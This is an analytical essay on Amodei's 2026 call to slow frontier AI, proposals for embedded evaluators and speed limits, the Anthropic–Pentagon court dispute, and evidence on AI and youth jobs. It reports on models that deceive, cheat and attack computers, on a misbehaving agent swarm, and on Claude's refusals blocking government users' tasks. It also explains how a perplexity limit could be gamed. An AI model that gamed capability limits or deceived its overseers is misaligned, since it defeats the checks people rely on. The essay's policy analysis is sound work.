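On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A few days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei writes that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He calls this "pacing", and says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

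Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

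His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access that employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
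2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments will have to help, because some forms of agreement raise legal difficulties.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

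Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They don't slow AI development themselves, but a promise to slow down is worth little unless someone inside the company can check whether the company is keeping it. Amodei says Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by November.

Agreement among companies is legally awkward because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Researchers had worked on such schemes well before September. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer and the others pause the relevant work until they have suitable safeguards. That pause has a clear trigger, but "the rate of unchecked AI progress" still has to be defined and given a unit of measurement.

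Amodei says pausing AI development made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Trying to make later models safe by studying the weak ones of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

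This is a good reason to prefer a slowdown in 2026 to one in 2023, but it doesn't explain what Amodei wrote in January 2026. Models were already misbehaving in these ways by then, so researchers could have used extra time well. In January he objected that a substantial slowdown was impossible, not that it would be useless. Both of his reasons for changing his mind concern how dangerous AI has become, and neither makes China more likely to cooperate.

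### What he gave up and what he kept

Amodei says American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slowed down more, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the alignment risks themselves and perhaps be able to dominate democracies militarily (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He therefore wants to protect the lead by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from China, stopping unauthorised distillation and improving security at AI companies.

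| January premise | Position in September and November |
|---|---|
| Many companies could build powerful AI | Kept |
| A company that stops alone achieves little, because others continue | Kept. Anthropic commits alone only to evaluators |
| Democracies can't substantially slow down, even together | Dropped. They must slow down, but by no more than their lead |
| Nobody could get authoritarian countries to stop | Softened. Governments should try to coordinate with them |
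| There is no meaningful way to enforce a deal | Softened. Verification is a serious challenge |
| Democracies should deny China chips and chip-making tools | Kept, with more measures against leaks |
| Stopping altogether is untenable | Kept. In November he calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" |

Amodei's position changed between January and September, but less than it appears. The limit he sets in September is the same as the buffer he described in January. He moved from hoping that democracies might use it to slow AI development slightly to thinking that they have to use it.

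Amodei's plan has a gap. He says an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but also that companies mustn't slow down by more than their lead over China, which seems to be a matter of months, judging by released models. Gaining a year or two would require export controls to widen that lead considerably, or China to slow down as well. The plan therefore probably depends most on a global slowdown, the step he treats as the least certain.

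### Does the hostile framing speed up the race?

Several critics think Amodei makes that step harder. The Decoder had already described the policy essay he published in June as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Greenblatt objects to the suggestion that democracies should use overwhelming power from AI to undermine authoritarian states and never include them in a deal. A government that expects this has a strong reason to race harder. Shultz adds that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI, and says American companies aren't being very careful to prevent it themselves.

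Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains how a lead in models becomes military domination. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and engineers as well as software. He also finds it inconsistent that Amodei treats AI as something that may escape human control when writing about safety, but as an obedient weapon of the state when writing about China. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and can't know in advance which will happen. Bauschard's most serious worry, which he takes from a report by FP Analytics, is that Beijing might see an approaching American victory as its last chance to act, and attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI.

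That danger comes more from the policy than from Amodei's wording. An overwhelming American lead would frighten Beijing however politely he described it. China also has its own military and economic reasons to want powerful AI, so it is hard to show that it would race any less if he wrote differently.

Tone probably matters more for a deal. Amodei asked China to coordinate in the same essay in which he asked Washington to cut off China's chips, and Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script. But some cooperation has survived. When the White House hosted a Chinese state visit in September, it announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in a note to his November essay. A hotline needs much less trust than a slowdown, because neither side has to give anything up.

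### Too much for Washington, too little for others

Other AI leaders quickly agreed with the September essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported it. Even Shultz was glad that the four men, who don't much like one another, were talking.

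Governments were less welcoming of a slowdown. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that President Trump called the push for one a conspiracy that helps China, Chinese state media called it a strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Amodei hadn't proposed a halt. Trump and the Chinese media were each partly right, because a slowdown would shrink America's lead while the chip measures would hold China back. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

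American voters may be more sympathetic. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Many of the 64% are probably thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than rogue agents, so they might not support the particular slowdown Amodei wants.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, replied that the companies are free to slow down now. Amodei would answer that the others would overtake any company that did. But the logic of the buffer applies to companies as well as countries, so a leading company could slow down until its rivals caught up. In practice, that would allow only a few weeks of caution, because the lead can change hands that quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28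 October, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, soon ranked above it. Sacks's reply is therefore more useful as a way to test the companies' sincerity than as a policy.

The columnist Parmy Olson thought the plan too weak. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, notes that no laboratory had previously committed to such steps unilaterally, but calls them modest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could also protect their position. Amodei partly answered this objection in November, when he asked for legislation including speed limits to prevent full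 recursive self-improvement.

### What would a speed limit measure?

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such limits need a measure that companies can't easily manipulate, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

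Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise and takes little computation. It tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models, so a company can often predict roughly when it will reach a limit.

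Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but criticised the metric in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A company could game a perplexity limit by mixing its model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a huge vocabulary. The right word's probability would fall from about a half to about a quarter and the perplexity would double from 2 to 4, yet the company would still have the original model. Inspectors with access to the company's systems could catch such a crude trick, which is another argument for embedded evaluators. Reinforcement learning poses a problem that inspectors couldn't fix. It can make a model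 much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could obey the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

Perplexity also has no natural threshold for human-level ability, since language models have long been better than people at guessing the next word. Companies would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to which degree of superhuman ability, and they would probably disagree. A mix of measures, including tests of AI research and hacking, would be harder to game but also harder to agree on.

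Britain is trying to reach agreement among governments instead. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but none of the compact's four headings would limit the speed of AI development. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so they could at least discuss such a limit there.

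### Has anything slowed?

AI development showed little sign of slowing by early December. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards, but researchers were publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in October. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

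Releases are a poor measure of capability, since a company can release many small improvements or hold back one large one, but better evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. Using data from OpenAI, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

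Companies might have moved even faster without the September essay, but nobody outside them can tell. Models released in October and November largely resulted from earlier decisions, so a slowdown that began in September might not be visible until 2027. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his framework voluntarily. The embedded evaluators should be among the first to know whether those steps include slowing development.

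## Limits on what governments and AI companies may do with AI

Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead over China even while they slow down, partly to defend themselves. In January he argued that democracies have to arm themselves with AI because nothing else will stop autocracies that have it. He also feared that a democratic government could use the same tools against its own people, because so few people are needed to operate them.

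### The case for arming democracies

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which he thinks has the clearest path to an AI-enabled dictatorship. He writes that if only one country's military controlled powerful AI, a war between it and another country would be like one between humans and mice.

Amodei considers two reasons why those other countries might be safe anyway. The first is nuclear deterrence, since a country facing conquest by drones could threaten to launch its missiles. He replies that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a government might take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever giving it a clear moment to fire. The second reason is that people will invent countermeasures, such as drones that fight drones.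 He accepts this but thinks countermeasures will work only if the defender's AI is about as good as the attacker's, so safety depends on a balance of power in AI that a runaway lead would destroy.

Much of Amodei's argument here is speculation about weapons that nobody has built. He grants that nuclear deterrence may still work, but he doesn't want to rely on it. He concludes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and says this is why Anthropic supplies AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its allies.

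### Fewer people who can refuse

Dictators need soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of these people will refuse to do terrible things. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Suppose that an unlawful order needs *n* people to carry it out, that each refuses with probability *r*, and that a single refusal is enough to stop it. The order succeeds with probability

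$$P = (1 - r)^n$$

If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, an order that needs 1,000 people succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that needs five people succeeds 95% of the time. Real armies can survive a few refusals, and soldiers influence one another, so the exact figures mean little. But the example shows how a country could lose an important safeguard without changing any law, if orders came to need fewer people.

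This danger exists in democracies too. Amodei compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and ahead of AI companies. He adds that the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, though he doesn't say which.

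### Four uses and where he draws the line

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he applies this rule to four uses of AI. In June, he added more specific proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

| Use | What he fears | Line in January | Added in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | A list of everyone who disagrees with the government | Never at home | Stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy law |
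| Mass propaganda | A personal AI that shapes someone's opinions over years | Never | Nothing specific |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Swarms of drones that could defeat any army or follow every citizen | Allowed, with great caution and safeguards | Ban them at home, and make them answer to courts and legislatures |
| Strategic decision-making | A "virtual Bismarck" that plans how to seize power | Allowed, with close scrutiny | Give people facing government action AI as good as the government's |

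Amodei would forbid democracies from using AI for surveillance and propaganda against their own people because he sees no legitimate reason for it. Using AI for weapons and strategy is harder to judge because Ukraine has needed drones to defend itself, and Taiwan probably would too if attacked.

The June proposals on weapons are meant to replace the soldier who refuses orders. A court or legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate oversight. Training is a weaker substitute than it looks, because a million drones that run the same model will probably all refuse or all obey, so they count as one soldier in the formula above. Whoever controls the training also decides what that soldier will refuse to do. An off switch avoids this problem, but an enemy might learn to use it, and judges may be too slow to stop an attack that lasts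 minutes.

### Recording the street corner

Amodei disagrees with people who think the United States needs no new rule on surveillance because the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, already forbids it. He says it would probably be constitutional for the government to record everything people say to each other in public places such as street corners. Until now, the government could have done little with so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all, connect them, and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

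This used to be impractical because it took too many people. If a million microphones each picked up ten hours of speech a day, listening to it all would take 1.25 million people working eight-hour days, and comparing what they heard would take more work. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. If AI could process an hour of speech for one cent (an invented price), processing all of it would cost $100,000 a day.

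Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in a 2012 Supreme Court case about tracking a car by GPS, writing that before computers, people's greatest protections of privacy were practical. Amodei may be too pessimistic about the courts, though. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though the phone company already holds them. A court could extend that reasoning to recordings of public speech, but that might take years, and the government could use the recordings in the meantime.

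Amodei supports new civil-liberties legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. An amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so it would almost certainly come too late if powerful AI arrives when he forecasts. Legislation is more realistic. Agencies can already buy information from data brokers that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and closing that loophole, as Amodei proposed in June, is a good place to start.

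Amodei also wants oversight from branches of government other than the executive, and an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. He would treat large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI, and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. He doesn't say which offensive uses he means or who would prosecute these crimes, and the United States, China and Russia are not members of the International Criminal Court. A taboo can still do some good without a court, since it makes a practice harder to admit and gives dissidents a standard to appeal to.

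### Limits on AI companies

Amodei finds it "somewhat awkward" to list AI companies as a danger, but he does so. They control data centres, understand the models best, and talk to tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and building most of the tools of an autocracy would be illegal for them. Manipulating their own users would be easier. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, can control such companies, and suggests that they publicly commit not to:

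- build or stockpile military hardware privately
- let single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways
- use their AI products as propaganda to sway public opinion in their own favour

The first promise is the easiest for outsiders to check, because weapons need factories and storage. The second is harder to check because outsiders can't see who inside a company is using its computers. The third is hard even to define, because a chatbot's favourable answer about AI regulation might be manipulation or might be correct.

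Amodei doesn't say who would enforce the promises he suggests, and he doesn't say in that passage that Anthropic has made them. Regulators or investors might sue a company over a false public statement, but only if they found out it was false. A company could also rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February.

In June, Amodei pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. Anthropic's constitution also requires Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but that rule lasts only as long as the company keeps training Claude to follow it. The embedded evaluators could be a better check on computing power if their agreement with the company lets them see who is using it and for what.

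### The dispute with the Pentagon

Within weeks of the January essay, Anthropic had to decide whether to keep its limits on military use when its customer rejected them. US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail.

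In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

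Anthropic had different reasons for the two refusals. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is the point of the street-corner example. On weapons, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The second refusal applies to today's Claude and could end as models improve. It is consistent with the essay, in which Amodei wants caution about autonomous weapons but accepts that democracies may need them.

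On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which implies that it endangers national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which implies that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

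At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and said that no military contractor could do *any* business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, the official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

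### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in March, but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the "supply chain risk" label, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The two courts' final rulings also conflict, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

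| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law guards against | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
| Is Claude a special risk? | No. Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | Yes. Built-in restrictions have stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
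| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No. It should have had one beforehand | Yes. It got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference, since Anthropic more easily counts as a "person" than as an "adversary". The judges also read the same events differently. The best-documented refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Judge Lin, an Anthropic executive had raised questions about that use with a contractor, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before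 it acted that the company had no objection.

Both courts used the January essay as evidence. Judge Lin counted it as part of the public criticism for which the government punished Anthropic. The appeals court drew the opposite conclusion, because the Pentagon kept negotiating after the essay appeared and acted only when the talks failed (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). That timing is reasonable evidence that the essay alone didn't cause the break, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon had no need to do that if it only wanted a different contract.

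Judge Lin's order permanently blocks the wider penalties but leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The appeals court's ruling keeps a narrower ban, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, describes as barring the military and its contractors from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Anthropic that the judges misread what Congress meant the law to cover.

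The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funds for a weapon, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier wrote its own rules, what the military could do would depend on which company had won the contract. The appeals court held that in a republic the President and the defence secretary must weigh the risks of using such a technology against the risks of going without it.

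The argument also has a practical side, because commanders who plan an operation around a tool need to know that it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court.) A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Having to make that call in the middle of a battle would be alarming, even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession.

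Amodei accepts much of this. He said in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something doesn't govern anyone, as long as the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The argument about elected officials therefore justifies ending the contract much better than it justifies the label. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She later dissented from the appeals ruling because she thought the law didn't authorise the action.

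"All lawful uses" also restricts less than it seems to. If Amodei is right that the law has not caught up with AI, some of the surveillance he fears is lawful now. The executive, the branch he most wants others to watch, usually decides first what the law permits. But Congress is elected too, and a statute against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied it. Such a statute would resolve the government's objection to suppliers setting the rules and give Amodei what he asked for in January.

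Without such a law, Anthropic's red lines protected people less than the quarrel suggests. Anthropic couldn't enforce them, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a forbidden use. (This helped Anthropic in court, because a supplier with no access can't sabotage anything.) OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. As of September, officials expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic's refusal probably did little to change what the military could do, although it did change who supplied the AI.

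The appeals court's reasoning also complicates Amodei's June proposals. He wants developers to train weapons to respect legitimate oversight, which means the weapons would sometimes refuse an order. The court treated Claude's built-in refusals as part of the evidence that it was a security risk. A supplier that added such a safeguard voluntarily might lose its contracts, so Congress or the Pentagon would have to require it.

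### Objections to the formula

Amodei doesn't specify which resemblances to an autocracy matter. Autocracies also have satellites and border checks, and few people think democracies should give those up. He seems to mean power that escapes accountability, but then whether a use of AI is acceptable depends more on who oversees it than on what it does. Propaganda is a difficult case. Amodei rules it out, yet he also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and it is hard to see how they would do that without trying to influence the people who live there. His ban on surveillance covers only domestic surveillance, so it wouldn't protect a German from being watched by American agencies, although Germany is a democracy and an ally.

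The formula is least helpful in an arms race. If China's drones become faster because no human approves their targets, the United States can match their speed only by giving up human approval too. It then cannot both keep up with autocracies and avoid resembling them, and Amodei gives no rule for choosing between the two.

Amodei also puts a lot of trust in democracies. Weapons last longer than a government's term, so arming a democracy also arms whoever governs it in ten years. This worry became more concrete in 2026 when, by Judge Lin's account, the US government, which Amodei most wanted to arm, punished his company for criticising it. In June Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share AI technology and require its members to adopt safeguards against repression at home. But the coalition would depend on American chips and models, so the other members could hardly expel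 the United States for breaking the rules.

Greenblatt's objection, that autocracies will race harder if they expect democracies to undermine them, also applies to the taboo. A taboo against AI-enabled repression needs some support from the governments most likely to practise it. Amodei also raises the stronger view that people can't accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A ruler who hears this view has little reason to negotiate, since no concession short of giving up power would be enough. Amodei could answer that staying silent is also risky, because a dictatorship with powerful AI might never fall.

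In June Amodei was somewhat more conciliatory, and said the coalition should gradually welcome countries that are less like its founders if they meet its standards. To join, China would still have to dismantle much of the surveillance that helps keep the Communist Party in power, which it is very unlikely to do in return for chips. Narrower limits require smaller concessions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to change how he governed at home.

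## Jobs, taxes and concentrated wealth

Amodei worries that if AI does most of the work, the people who own it will no longer need everyone else's labour, and ordinary citizens will lose leverage that has helped to preserve democracy. In January he called this the economic concentration of power, and he feared it was already beginning. He has a similar worry about drone armies, because a government that has one no longer depends on soldiers who might refuse its orders.

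His other economic worry is that AI will take over people's jobs. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he stood by that in January 2026. He thinks the economy might still grow by 10–20% a year, which would double it every four to seven years, so the difficulty would be sharing the gains.

The forecast is less specific than it sounds, because Amodei sometimes says "displace" and sometimes "disrupt", and AI can disrupt a job without anyone losing it. Counting from 2025, it covers 2026 to 2030. In January he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some critics had missed the time range.

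### Why AI might differ from the tractor

Amodei accepts the usual account of how machines affect work. At first, farm machinery did only part of a farmer's job. Even when machines did 90% of the job, a farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much food. Once machines did nearly everything, people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few percent do now.

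Amodei gives four reasons why he thinks AI will affect jobs differently from earlier machines. It is improving much faster than they did. It covers so much of human thinking that someone who loses a job in finance can't easily switch to law or consulting, because AI will be disrupting those fields too. It seems to overtake weaker workers before stronger ones in every field, so it could leave people of lower ability without work, and retraining may not help them. And AI companies look for each remaining weakness and train it away, often within months, whereas the tasks older machines couldn't do left work for people.

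Many economists answer that new technology spreads slowly. Amodei agrees, and says this is why he allows up to five years for the job losses when powerful AI might be only one or two years away. But he thinks slow adoption will only delay the losses, because start-ups will either help old firms adopt AI or replace them. A French survey partly supports both sides, since firms adopted generative AI quickly but were slow to get much out of it. Genre and Parpais report that the Banque de France questioned about 7,000 firms in early 2026, and that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, but only 31% of the users had seen productivity gains. Firms expected only a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

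Another objection is that technology creates new tasks as well as destroying old ones. Amodei replies that AI will be good at the new tasks too. That follows if AI is better than people at almost everything, but his forecast about entry-level jobs concerns an earlier stage, when people may still do a tenth of the job and be able to expand that part. He made this point himself in May. Fortune (2026) took it as a sign that he had moderated his views, but the January essay already makes the same argument about the period before machines can do everything.

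The theory of comparative advantage offers a subtler reason for hope. Even if AI is better at every task, it pays to leave people the tasks where its advantage is smallest, so that AI can concentrate on the others. Amodei answers that this starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even tiny costs of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit. Suppose that an hour of AI time costs *c*, and that AI does *k* times as much of some task in an hour as a person does. An employer will then pay a person at most

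$$w = \frac{c}{k}$$

for an hour of that task. If AI time costs $10 an hour and *k* is 1,000, the highest wage is one cent. But *k* might be only 2 for some kinds of care work, which would allow a wage of $5. And if computing power were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $10,000, even the worker facing a thousandfold disadvantage could earn $10. Comparative advantage can therefore protect wages as long as chips are scarce or some tasks remain hard for AI. Amodei's reply assumes that neither will last.

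He also doubts that people can retreat into physical work, because he expects AI to speed up robotics. He is less certain about jobs that need a human touch, but says his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than that of the people caring for her during a difficult pregnancy.

### What the payrolls show

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how easily language models could do the work.

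They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three, so young people's employment in exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

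Firms mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms and programmers. This fits Amodei's worry about entry-level jobs, but not his idea that AI advances from lower to higher levels of ability. The effect seems to depend on experience instead, perhaps because AI is good at what textbooks teach and worse at what people learn on the job.

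Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their sample, which contains few very small firms, than in national surveys. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is suspiciously early for an effect of AI, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

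The French results are similar. *Generative AI*, an October study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. When hiring and departures fall equally, a firm stays the same size but has fewer openings for applicants.

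Statistics Canada found no such pattern in labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026, a drop of about 18%. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%, a drop of about 6%. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell by about a quarter, but it had been unusually high during the pandemic, when firms may have hired too many people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, also points to tariffs and immigration.

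The Canadian age group includes many teenagers who work in shops and restaurants, which may hide what is happening to new graduates. But the study shows that a fall in youth hiring is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

So far the evidence gives some support to the direction of Amodei's forecast but very little to its size. None of these studies shows anything close to the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and in July Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect on American jobs, according to Fortune. But the forecast has four years left. The American gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It would reach 50% in 2033 if it kept growing by four percentage points every eleven months, or in spring 2030, just within Amodei's forecast period, if it kept growing by the same proportion. Two data points can't show which path is right,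 and a 50% gap would not mean that half the jobs had gone, because part of the gap comes from growth elsewhere.

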